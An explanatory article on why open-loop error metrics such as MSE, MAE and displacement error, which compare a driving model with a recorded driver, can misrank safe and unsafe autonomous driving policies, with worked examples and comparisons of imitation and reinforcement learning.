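# Why matching a recorded human driver does not measure driving ability

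## How is a driving model scored, with and without letting it drive?

Self-driving software turns sensor readings into movements of the car. Engineers long built it as a chain of modules for detecting objects, predicting where they will go, planning a path and steering along it, and they could test each module separately. In end-to-end driving, a neural network makes the main driving decisions instead. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that such a network has no intermediate outputs to check, so researchers have to judge its driving decisions directly.

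Researchers can score a driving model in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they replay recorded drives and compare the model's decisions with the recorded driver's. In closed-loop evaluation, they give the model control of a car, in a simulator or on a road, and observe how it drives. The names refer to feedback. When the model controls the car, each action changes what its cameras record next, but its decisions cannot change a recording.

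### What goes in and what comes out

A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and the ego vehicle is the car it controls. The observations are mostly camera images, often with lidar scans (distance measurements by laser), the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". Some policies output control values for the next instant, which are a steering angle plus either a speed or accelerator and brake settings. Others output waypoints, which are positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a separate controller works out the steering and braking. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, report that early systems mostly used control values because these are easy to collect, and they see no clear gap in performance between the two designs. The choice of output determines the unit of an open-loop score,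 which is an angle for steering and metres for waypoints.

Policies acquire their skill by imitation, by trial and error, or by both. Imitation learning starts with an expert, usually a human driver and sometimes an automated program, whose drives the researchers record. The recording, or log, holds the sensor data, the expert's actions and the movements of the surrounding traffic. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ until its outputs lie as close as possible to the expert's. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the quantity to minimise as

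$$L(\theta) = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}, \qquad d_i = \ell(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is one of N recorded situations, $a_i$ is what the expert did in it, $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the policy's output, and $\ell$ measures the difference, typically as a squared error. An open-loop test often applies this same formula to logs not used in training, so it tests a policy trained by imitation on the same task it was trained to do.

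Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Tampuu and colleagues found that designers commonly reward speed towards the goal and subtract points for crashes or for straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. The reward need not refer to how people drive. The policy crashes often in its early attempts, which is why almost all the reinforcement learning work that Chen and colleagues reviewed was done in simulation. Current systems often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage routine in which imitation supplies basic competence and a later stage, in many cases reinforcement learning, refines it.

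### The same model, tested twice

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) ran the same set of models through both kinds of test. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns with traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather. Their expert was a program that had access to the exact map and position of every road user. Each model received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and returned a steering angle. The expert supplied the accelerator and brake values, so only steering was tested.

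For the open-loop test, the researchers set aside several hours of the expert's driving. The test software gives the model a recorded image, along with the speed and command that go with it, and compares the model's steering angle with the expert's. If the model returns 3 degrees left where the expert steered 1 degree left, the software records the difference of 2 degrees and discards the model's angle. The next image also comes from the recording, so it shows the road from the expert's position in the lane even if the model's angle would have sent the car towards the kerb. The score is the average difference over all the images.

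For the closed-loop test, the researchers put the car at a starting point in the town and set a destination. The simulator draws the camera's view and the model returns a steering angle. This time the simulator turns the wheels by that angle, moves the car and the other traffic forward by a fraction of a second, and draws the view from the new position. If the model steers too far left, the next image is drawn from too far left, and the model has to correct for it. The cycle repeats until the car arrives or the trial fails. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trials. The researchers ran one evaluation in the town where they had collected the training data, under a clear noon sky, and another in an unfamiliar town in soft rain at sunset. They recorded how many trials the car completed, how much of the distance to the goal it covered, and how many kilometres it drove between infractions such as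 collisions. None of these figures uses the expert's steering, and they correlated only weakly with the open-loop scores.

### Distance from the expert

For control values the two usual open-loop scores are mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE). With $a_i$ for the expert's steering angle at moment i and $\hat{a}_i$ for the model's,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\hat{a}_i)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i-\hat{a}_i|$$

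Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error, so it gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does, and the two can rank models differently. A model that misses by 2 degrees in each of four frames has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. A model that matches the expert in three frames and misses by 6 degrees in the fourth has an MAE of 1.5 and an MSE of 9. The second model is better by MAE but worse by MSE.

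For waypoints, researchers measure the straight-line distance between the planned and the recorded position at each time step. The average over the plan is the average displacement error (ADE), and the distance at the last step is the final displacement error (FDE). Many papers reported these figures without an equation, *ReCoG* (2020) complained, which left readers unsure whether the errors were squared. Its own definitions, for a plan of T steps, are

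$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_t-x_t)^2+(\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2} \qquad \text{FDE} = \sqrt{(\hat{x}_T-x_T)^2+(\hat{y}_T-y_T)^2}$$

In this example, an expert drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a model plans to slow down slightly and move one lane to the left. Each position is given as metres forward, then metres to the left.

| Time | Expert | Plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
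| 2 s | (20, 0) | (20, 0) | 0 |
| 4 s | (40, 0) | (40, 1) | 1 |
| 6 s | (60, 0) | (57, 4) | 5 |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. For the same waypoints, the MSE is the average squared distance, 26 / 3, or about 8.7 square metres. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025) defines MAE for paths by adding up the absolute differences in each coordinate, so the last step counts as 3 + 4 = 7 metres and the MAE is about 2.7 metres. Many papers call displacement error "L2 error", after the mathematical name for straight-line distance.

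### Quality of the drive

Closed-loop scores describe what happened to the car. Two of the most common appear in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long and built around one of 44 situations such as a detour or another car cutting in. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, define them as

$$\text{Success rate} = \frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n_{\text{total}}} \qquad \text{Driving Score} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{total}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{total}}} R_i \prod_{j} p_{i,j}$$

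A route counts as a success only if the car reaches the destination in the allotted time without breaking a rule. The Driving Score gives partial credit by taking $R_i$, the percentage of route i that the car completed, and multiplying it by a penalty factor $p_{i,j}$ below 1 for each infraction. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, whose scheme Bench2Drive follows, the factor is 0.70 for running a red light, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian.

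Jia and colleagues give the example of three cars that each complete 90% of a route. The car that runs no red lights scores 90, the one that runs one scores 90 × 0.7 = 63, and the one that runs two scores 90 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1. If a fourth car reaches its destination without a fault, it scores 100. The Driving Score for the four is then 297.1 / 4, or about 74, while the success rate is 25%, because the first three cars never arrived.

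In March 2025 CARLA changed the penalty formula on its public leaderboard, after entrants found that they could score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. The new formula, given in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, divides route completion by 1 plus the sum of the penalties, with 0.40 for each red light, so the run with two red lights now scores 90 / 1.8 = 50. Readers therefore need to know which version of the formula produced a Driving Score to interpret it.

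### Why test a driver without driving?

Testing every small improvement on a real car is expensive, and an experimental model in real traffic puts people in danger. A simulator removes the danger, but according to Chen and colleagues, building one requires setting up the scene, moving the other road users, generating what the cameras and lidar would record, and modelling the physics of the car. Simulated images still differ from real ones, so a model that does well in simulation may not do well on real roads.

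An open-loop test needs only logs containing sensor readings, a goal and the path the expert took. The images and traffic are real, nobody can get hurt, and every model can be tested on the same frames. Yang and colleagues call the method inexpensive and reproducible, whereas *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes closed-loop benchmarks as expensive and high in variance. Researchers also use open-loop tests partly out of habit. Codevilla and colleagues note that computer vision researchers routinely evaluate algorithms against a fixed dataset with known answers. Tampuu and colleagues cite seven papers on end-to-end models with only open-loop results.

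Much of this testing has used nuScenes, a public collection of real drives recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned release of 1,500 hours of human driving from four cities, with an open-loop task and closed-loop tasks in which other road users either repeat the log or react to the car the model is driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) falls between the two approaches. The model makes a single four-second plan from real sensor data, and a simple simulation plays it out while other road users do not react. The plan's grade, called the PDM Score, covers safety, progress and comfort.

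Closed-loop testing has become more common, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Researchers still use displacement errors, however. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider these errors weak as final evidence but still recommend reporting open-loop trajectory quality alongside closed-loop results.

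### The objection

Tampuu and colleagues caution that in open-loop evaluation, similarity to a single expert's style "might not be a fair measure of driving ability", because there might be several equally correct ways to behave in a situation. They see this problem especially in reinforcement learning, which may produce policies that are safe but "not human-like according to mean errors". They therefore conclude that open-loop evaluation "is restricted to IL" (imitation learning).

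The argument is three sentences long and is not backed by an experiment. Its conclusion describes what researchers were doing in 2020, but the word "hence" implies that they were also right not to score reinforcement learning this way. Shortly afterwards, the survey cites the results of Codevilla and colleagues for a separate point, that a good open-loop score does not guarantee good driving. Those results cannot settle whether the argument is correct, because all the models in that study had learned by imitation, and because a weak correlation between open-loop scores and driving can have other causes, such as a car drifting into situations the expert never met. Tampuu and colleagues still think open-loop testing is useful for tuning a model and for choosing which candidates to test in closed loop.

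The lane change in the table is an example of this. Its ADE is 2 metres, while a copy of the expert's path would score 0. If the left lane was empty, those 2 metres penalise the model for a decision that many good drivers might have made. If a lorry was in that lane, the plan ends in a collision, but its ADE is still 2 metres. How much this undermines open-loop scores depends on how often real traffic allows a second good choice, and on whether the penalty for making that choice is large enough to rank a worse driver above a better one.

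## Why does an average error penalise driving that is just as safe?

The objection by Tampuu and colleagues leaves several steps for the reader to fill in. Written out in full, it has five premises.

1. In many traffic situations, more than one action is safe, lawful and in keeping with the route.
2. For each situation, a log contains a single action, the one that the expert took.
3. An open-loop error is the distance between the model's action and the expert's. It grows with that distance, whether or not the model's action is dangerous.
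4. Driving ability is the ability to reach a destination safely and lawfully. It does not include making the same choices as one particular driver.
5. The penalty for a safe alternative is sometimes larger than the penalty for a real mistake.

The conclusion is that an open-loop error can rank a better driver below a worse one.

Elsewhere in the survey, Tampuu and colleagues write that a variety of paths are often equally valid and safe, and they describe planners that first map where it is safe to drive and then pick a path from that map. The definition of driving ability is more open to dispute. The survey also cites an argument that human-like driving is more comfortable and safer, and anyone who accepts it may want a test to reward resemblance to people. But a human driver could pass a parked van on either side, and a log records only one choice, so measuring error against the log would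 penalise the other even though it is just as human.

Tampuu and colleagues never state that an average error can penalise a safe alternative more than a mistake, but their conclusion depends on it. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen.

### Where drivers can reasonably differ

The usual example is an obstacle that some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, as in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019). Similarly, a car going straight on a quiet three-lane road can often use any lane.

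Drivers also choose when to go. Guan and colleagues give the example of an unprotected turn, where a driver must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow and may wait, creep forward or proceed.

Speed can vary even when the path is fixed. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes an expert program, recorded in CARLA, that always kept to the centre of the lane and changed lanes only at set places. Its target speed was 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, depending on whether it was driving normally, crossing an intersection, passing near pedestrians or stopping. A green light does not show whether it is about to change, so a model cannot predict with certainty which of these speeds the expert will choose next. This uncertainty comes partly from missing information rather than from a free choice between speeds, but an error formula makes no distinction between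 the two.

Drivers also differ in personal style. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, point out that different combinations of steering and acceleration can be safe on the way into a bend. Human drivers also don't always keep strictly to the rules. In the test set that *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, the human driver stayed within the mapped vehicle lanes for three seconds in 91.5% of samples. In some of the others, the driver moved onto an advisory cycle lane to pass a stopped truck. A model that waited behind the truck would have stayed in its lane but scored worse.

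For some of these choices, a compromise between two safe options is unsafe. Any speed between 45 and 50 km/h is reasonable, but a path midway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right leads into the obstacle.

### A box in the road

Suppose a box 40 cm wide lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. A car 1.8 metres wide will hit it if the centre of the car passes within 1.1 metres of the centre of the box. Half of all drivers pass with the centre of the car 1.5 metres to the left of the box's centre, and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. Either way they leave a gap of 40 cm.

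A model that always passes on the left matches the recorded driver half the time and is 3 metres away the other half. Its MSE is (0² + 3²) / 2 = 4.5 and its MAE is (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5. A model that drives straight into the box is 1.5 metres away from every recorded driver, so its MSE is 1.5² = 2.25 and its MAE is 1.5. The model that hits the box therefore has half the MSE of the model that avoids it, and the same MAE.

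An even split is a special case, so the table also gives the scores when 70% of drivers pass on the left and 30% on the right.

| Model's path | Hits the box? | MSE, 50/50 | MAE, 50/50 | MSE, 70/30 | MAE, 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m left | No | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 m left | Yes | 2.61 | 1.5 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Straight ahead | Yes | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 m right | No | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

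With the 70/30 split, the path 0.6 metres left of centre has the lowest possible MSE, but a car on that path still hits the box. MAE does better because it is lowest on the side most drivers choose. But a model that passes safely on the right has an MAE of 2.1, which is higher than the MAE of either collision. ADE and FDE behave like MAE here.

### Why the average driver wins

The MSE figures follow from a short derivation. Let A be the position of a recorded driver, which varies from one driver to the next. Let μ be the average of those positions and σ² their variance, meaning the average squared distance from μ. For a model at position a, the expected squared error is

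$$E[(a-A)^2] = (a-\mu)^2 + 2(a-\mu)\,E[\mu-A] + E[(\mu-A)^2] = (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

We first write a − A as (a − μ) + (μ − A) and expand the square. The middle term averages to zero because drivers' deviations from their average cancel out.

The variance σ² depends only on the drivers, so it is the same for every model in the test and cannot affect their ranking. The ranking depends only on (a − μ)², the squared distance from the average human position. In the 70/30 case that average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.6 metres to the left. A path at that position gets the best score, although no driver in the example takes it. The variance is 1.89, so the safe pass on the left scores 1.89 + 0.9² = 2.7 and the safe pass on the right scores 1.89 + 2.1² = 6.3, as in the table.

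By the same formula, if a second driver, picked at random, faces the same box, the expected squared difference between the two drivers is 2σ². In the 50/50 case that is 4.5, twice the score for driving into the box. A model that reproduced human behaviour perfectly, going left and right as often as people do, would also score 4.5.

This problem was known long before deep learning was used in cars. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) used the same derivation to show that a flexible enough neural network, trained on squared error with unlimited data, outputs the average of the correct answers for each input. Bishop warned that the average of several correct answers "is not necessarily itself a correct value". One of his test problems was to find joint angles that place a robot's hand at a given point. Two arm positions can often reach the same point, but the average of their angles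 generally misses it. He proposed instead a network that outputs a probability distribution with several peaks, one for each option.

Bishop was writing about training, but testing on MSE uses the same formula, so what a network learns when trained on MSE shows what scores well when tested on it. Glassner and colleagues reach the same result for driving. When some drivers overtake an obstacle on the left and others on the right, squared error favours driving straight into it. Machado and Antonelo add that a real network, with limited data and capacity, may settle on one of the options instead.

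### Mean and median

MAE has a different optimum, the median. Moving a path one centimetre to the left brings it one centimetre closer to every driver on its left and one centimetre further from every driver on its right. The average distance therefore falls as long as more drivers are on the left, and stops falling when half are on each side. With a 50/50 split, every path between the two groups has half the drivers on each side, which explains the column of identical scores. With a 70/30 split, the median is the majority's own path.

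The median path can be unsafe, even though it is safer than the mean in this example. Suppose a fifth of the recorded drivers are in high vans that pass over the box, and the rest split evenly between left and right. The median path is then straight ahead. A low car that takes it hits the box but has an MAE of 1.2, which is lower than the 1.5 for a car that passes safely on the left.

The difference between mean and median also matters outside driving. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the simulation generated the prices and always forecast the true expected value, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because low prices were common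 and the median was well below the mean. Gneiting concluded that such comparisons can be badly misleading unless the error measure matches the task.

Neither measure fits the task of driving, which is to find any safe action. The mean or median of what people did is not necessarily safe. MAE is still the better of the two in practice, since it correlates more closely with closed-loop results.

### What happens on a real road

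In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023) tested the averaging problem on a real car. Their opening example is a tree that drivers pass on the left and right equally often, so that a model trained on their average steers into the trunk. They report a milder version in practice, where models trained to output a single steering angle tended to swerve slightly towards a side road where it joined the main road.

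In one test, several networks steered a Lexus along a narrow gravel rally road in Estonia. The car drove at 80% of the speed recorded in an earlier human drive, and a safety driver could take over. On three stretches with side roads, a network trained to minimise mean absolute error (MAE) swerved in 89% of passes, compared with 33% for a mixture density network, a design by Bishop. These figures count a slight swerve as half.

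Nearly all the human drivers had kept to the main road, so the median action was to carry straight on, and a model that minimised MAE perfectly would not have swerved. Real networks evidently do not reach that minimum, so training on MAE does not reliably prevent averaging.

However, the network that swerved most also drove best overall. The safety driver intervened an average of 1.7 times per run for that network, compared with 3.7 for the mixture density network. The gap could be partly chance, because each network had only three runs and the mixture density network's interventions ranged from one to five per run. Balesni and colleagues' explanation is that only a few junctions on the route called for a choice, and the simpler training method worked better on the rest of the road.

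Averaging can even prevent collisions. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a model on their four-speed expert, it drove at every speed from 0 to 29 km/h. It slowed down when the right speed was uncertain, for example because a cyclist might cut in, which gave it time to stop. In a version that always chose the most likely speed, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the speeds again, weighted by the model's confidence, lowered the rate to 0.83.

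The average of several good actions can cause a collision, produce a slight swerve or be sensibly cautious. In all three cases, it has the lowest possible mean squared error (MSE).

### A late start

Timing produces larger errors than steering does. Suppose an expert pulls away from a junction and drives down the street at 10 metres per second. A model plans the same path at the same speed but starts one second later, perhaps to let a cyclist go first. Assume both cars reach full speed instantly. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the expert is 10, 20 and 30 metres down the street, and the model is at 0, 10 and 20 metres. They are 10 metres apart at each of these times, so the ADE and the FDE are both 10 metres and the MSE is 100.

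Suppose a plan starts on time but drifts towards the pavement, so that it is 1, 2 and then 3 metres to the side. Its ADE is 2 metres, a fifth of the ADE for waiting a second, even though it leaves the road.

An average error penalises driving that is just as safe because a car covers far more ground along the road than across it. A delay adds an error equal to the car's speed multiplied by the delay, so one second adds 10 metres in town and 30 metres on a fast motorway. A lane change adds about 3.5 metres at any speed.

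The differences between planners in published comparisons are much smaller. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners on 151 difficult scenes from a dataset by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Their average displacement errors over five seconds ranged from 2.44 to 2.62 metres, a gap of 0.18 metres. If a planner matched the expert but started one second late at 10 metres per second in only four of the 151 scenes, its average error would rise by more than 0.18 metres.

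### Does the penalty average out?

One could object that these penalties are a matter of luck and should even out over thousands of logs, because the recorded driver goes left in some logs and right in others.

This is partly correct. In a large dataset, no model gets a worse score just because one particular driver went the other way. If half the drivers pass on each side, a model that always passes on the left gets the same score as one that always passes on the right. More generally, the ranking still holds if all the models are about equally far from the average driver.

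Squared and absolute errors are never negative, so an error in one scene cannot cancel an error in another. With more data, the average squared error approaches (a − μ)² + σ², a formula Bishop derived for an infinite dataset. The (a − μ)² term, which is the squared distance from the average driver, does not shrink as the dataset grows.

Rarity does not protect the ranking either. Suppose one scene in a hundred contains the box from the example, with drivers split evenly. Model A passes on the left and has an MSE of 0.02 in the other 99 scenes. Model B drives into the box and has an MSE of 0.04 in the others, so it is less accurate there as well. Their overall scores are

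$$\text{A: } 0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 4.5 = 0.065 \qquad \text{B: } 0.99 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 2.25 = 0.062$$

Model B wins. It has twice the error on ordinary roads and a collision in every hundredth scene.

Averaging over a large dataset can also hide dangerous mistakes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that recordings of real driving are almost entirely uneventful. Near-collisions and pedestrians who step out suddenly are rare, so a model's mistakes in those situations may have little effect on its average error over all frames.

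### Does a navigation command settle the matter?

Giving a model a navigation command removes one kind of ambiguity, but it does not leave only one correct action. Without the command, a network at a junction cannot determine whether the recorded driver wanted to turn. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, quote an early observation by Dean Pomerleau, a pioneer of neural-network driving, that at a fork a network may output two widely different directions and make the steering oscillate. They therefore gave their network a navigation command during both training and testing.

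A command reduces σ² from the variance among all drivers to the variance among drivers with the same command. The reduction is large at a junction, where the command separates drivers who turn left from those who turn right. The command doesn't reduce σ² at the box, because both groups of drivers there have the same command, to follow the road. Codevilla and colleagues describe the expert's action as depending on a hidden state of intentions, goals and prior knowledge, and state that the command need not convey all of it.

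Machado and Antonelo likewise distinguish the choice of route from other valid actions that drivers take but the data does not label. The model that Jaeger and colleagues studied received exact points along its route, about 30 metres apart on average, rather than just a command, but it still had to choose between several plausible speeds.

Researchers could make the commands more detailed, for example "pass the box on the left" or "wait two seconds, then turn", but someone would then have to label every choice in the logs. The commands would also give the model the decisions that the test is supposed to assess, so a model that could not determine when it was safe to turn could still get a high score.

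### Equal error, unequal danger

Dangerous driving can also score as well as safe driving. The earlier lane change had the same ADE whether or not there was a lorry in the left lane. Aich and colleagues make the same point about merging left or right on a motorway.

This is possible because the formula contains only the model's position and the expert's. Other vehicles and the box affect the score only through the drivers who steered around them. If the expert stayed in the middle lane, the expert's path does not show which neighbouring lane was free.

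In simulation, plans closer to the human path have sometimes been more dangerous. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examines a driving model called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. Plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed episodes. Closeness may not have caused the collisions, since slow, dense traffic could produce both short distances and more crashes. A second result avoids this problem by comparing the same episodes before and after the planned paths were adjusted. Adjustments of only centimetres raised VaVAM's closed-loop score by 16.5 points. The same method raised the score of another model, UniAD, by 9.5 points while moving its plans slightly further from the human path.

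Sun and colleagues had annotators compare each planned path with the expert's and decide whether the difference introduced a new threat, such as a risk of collision or a failure to give way. The planner with the lowest displacement error, 2.44 metres, added a threat in 65% of scenes. The next, at 2.46 metres, did so in 53%, and the one with the highest error, 2.62 metres, in 51%. Lower error went with more frequent threats, although three planners are too few to establish a general pattern. Among the plans of a single planner, larger displacements tended to go with more threats, but this relationship was weaker across different planners.

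## Why was open-loop scoring confined to imitation learning, and should it be?

An average error can rank a safe driver below a dangerous one, regardless of how either learned to drive. Tampuu and colleagues nevertheless treated open-loop evaluation differently depending on the training method. They accepted it, with reservations, for imitation learning, and added that it "is not used for models trained with RL" (reinforcement learning). Their argument depends on the two kinds of training having different aims.

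### What a reward leaves open

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple reward. A simulated car received +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of the box in the road, this car would earn +1 for reaching its destination whether it passed the box on the left or the right, so the reward gives it no reason to choose the recorded driver's side.

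Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and let D(π) be its average distance from the expert's actions. The two kinds of training then solve different problems:

$$\text{Reinforcement learning: } \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{Imitation learning: } \min_{\pi} D(\pi)$$

The first problem does not involve D. Two policies can both earn the highest possible reward and differ widely in D, so D cannot show which drives better. For an imitator, however, D is the training objective, so measuring it on new logs shows whether the network learned to reproduce the expert or only memorised the training drives.

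This makes D a fair test of imitation but not of driving, even for policies trained to imitate. The objection doesn't depend on how a policy was trained. A policy that passes the box on the right gets the same error whether it learned to do so from a reward or from a driver who preferred the right.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained four imitators, whose results show how fit and driving ability can differ. The four networks had the same design but learned from different amounts of human driving in Waymo's public recordings. The researchers measured how often each network's choice of movement came close to the human's in new recordings. They then let each network drive among replayed traffic and counted the scenarios in which it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

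| Human driving used for training | Choices close to the human's | Scenarios completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72.4% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 87.3% | 37% |
| 3 hours | 92.6% | 54% |
| 30 hours | 94.9% | 67% |

Fit and driving improved together, so fit was a useful guide to which of these four networks drove best. But the network that agreed with the human 95% of the time still failed in a third of the scenarios, probably in large part because small errors accumulated. The same researchers also trained a policy by reward, with no human driving data, and it completed 97% of the scenarios.

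Restricting open-loop scores to models trained by imitation would not make them reliable, because Codevilla and colleagues tested only such models in 2018 and found that the scores correlated weakly with driving performance.

### The line in practice

The statement was roughly accurate for research in 2020. But the survey already mentioned policies that learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and its list of common rewards included a penalty for straying from a reference trajectory. For a policy trained with that penalty, staying close to a given path is part of the task.

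The two groups of researchers were still largely separate in 2025. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one group that trains policies by reinforcement learning in simulators and another that imitates recorded trajectories, and says the separation was growing. Yet the paper's own training data comes from Bench2Drive, whose developers recorded the driving of Think2Drive, a program trained by reinforcement learning. Open-loop error on those logs therefore measures how far a policy's trajectory is from that of a driver that learned from rewards.

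By 2026, open-loop scoring was no longer confined to imitation learning. Yang and colleagues list more than a dozen refined driving models with open-loop results on nuScenes or on Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving. Several of these models used reinforcement learning, including AutoVLA and NoRD, which have average displacement errors of 2.96 and 2.89 metres over five seconds on the Waymo data.

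The meaning of a policy's displacement error depends on the reward it was trained on. Drive-R1's reward includes trajectory accuracy, so the model was trained partly to stay close to the log. Other researchers use NAVSIM's PDM Score as the reward. Many also add a penalty that keeps the policy near its imitation-trained starting point, and displacement error then partly reflects how strong that penalty was.

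The nuScenes results also show why distance from the log should be reported with a safety measure. VDRive and AutoDrive-P3 both used reinforcement learning. VDRive's plans are closer to the log on average, at 0.29 metres compared with 0.33, but their collision rate is three times as high. These collisions are between a plan and recorded traffic, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen on the road.

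Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence for all such models because an open-loop test cannot show accumulating errors, interaction with other drivers or recovery from mistakes, which researchers hope to improve by refining a policy. Yang and colleagues do not base this view on the existence of multiple correct behaviours.

Policies that learn from rewards alone are still mostly evaluated without open-loop scoring. *nuPlan* offers an open-loop task, but in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used only the closed-loop task with reactive traffic, which they considered the most realistic. *DriveZero* (2026) compares its reward-trained policies on six closed-loop evaluations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results on the simulator HUGSIM and the second version of NAVSIM.

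A rule based on training method is therefore ambiguous for a growing number of models. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of closed-loop training, accordingly treats imitation, reinforcement learning and their combinations as options within one range of training objectives.

### Safe driving far from the log

Tampuu and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning might produce policies that are safe but have a large average error when compared with human driving. The best test of this prediction is self-play, in which every car in a simulation runs the same policy, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves.

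Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a policy in it over 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play, without any human driving data. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. They tested the policy on 44,097 eight-second scenarios from Waymo's recordings, among simulated cars that follow the recorded paths but adjust their speed. The table compares the policy's results with earlier ones on the same benchmark. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation learning, and DQN is an older reinforcement learning method.

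| Driver | Distance from the log (ADE) | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 0 m | 0.61% | 0.32% |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.26 m | 4.59% | 1.11% |
| GIGAFLOW | 5.87 m | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| DQN | 9.83 m | 6.50% | 3.74% |

The GIGAFLOW policy was more than twice as far from the recorded human driver as the imitator was, but it had about a tenth as many collisions. It also collided slightly less often than the replayed human, whose distance from the log is zero by definition, though that comparison favors the policy because a replayed car cannot react to simulated traffic. The researchers examined the policy's 187 collisions and judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. Most of the others came from erratic simulated cars or scenarios that began with the policy's car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian.

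These distances come from closed-loop driving, where a small early difference can grow over eight seconds, so they are not open-loop errors. They still confirm the prediction that a policy can drive safely even when it is far from the logged trajectory. The size of the gap in collisions is less certain, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues corrected faults in the simulated traffic and took the imitator's results from an earlier publication.

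DQN was further from the human than GIGAFLOW and crashed far more, so being far from the human does not show that a policy has found a clever alternative. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They usually turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions, but they disregarded stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. A large displacement error could come from faults like these or from a harmless lane change.

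### Reweighting the log

Statisticians have a method for judging one policy from the records of another, known as off-policy evaluation. Its basic form, importance weighting, uses the outcomes of the recorded drives and gives no credit for similarity as such. For n drives of T steps each, the estimated value of a policy π is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

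Here $R_i$ is the outcome of drive i, for example 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise. β is the probability that the expert takes the recorded action $a_{i,t}$ in situation $s_{i,t}$, and π is the probability that the new policy takes it. A drive counts for more if the new policy would be more likely than the expert to produce it.

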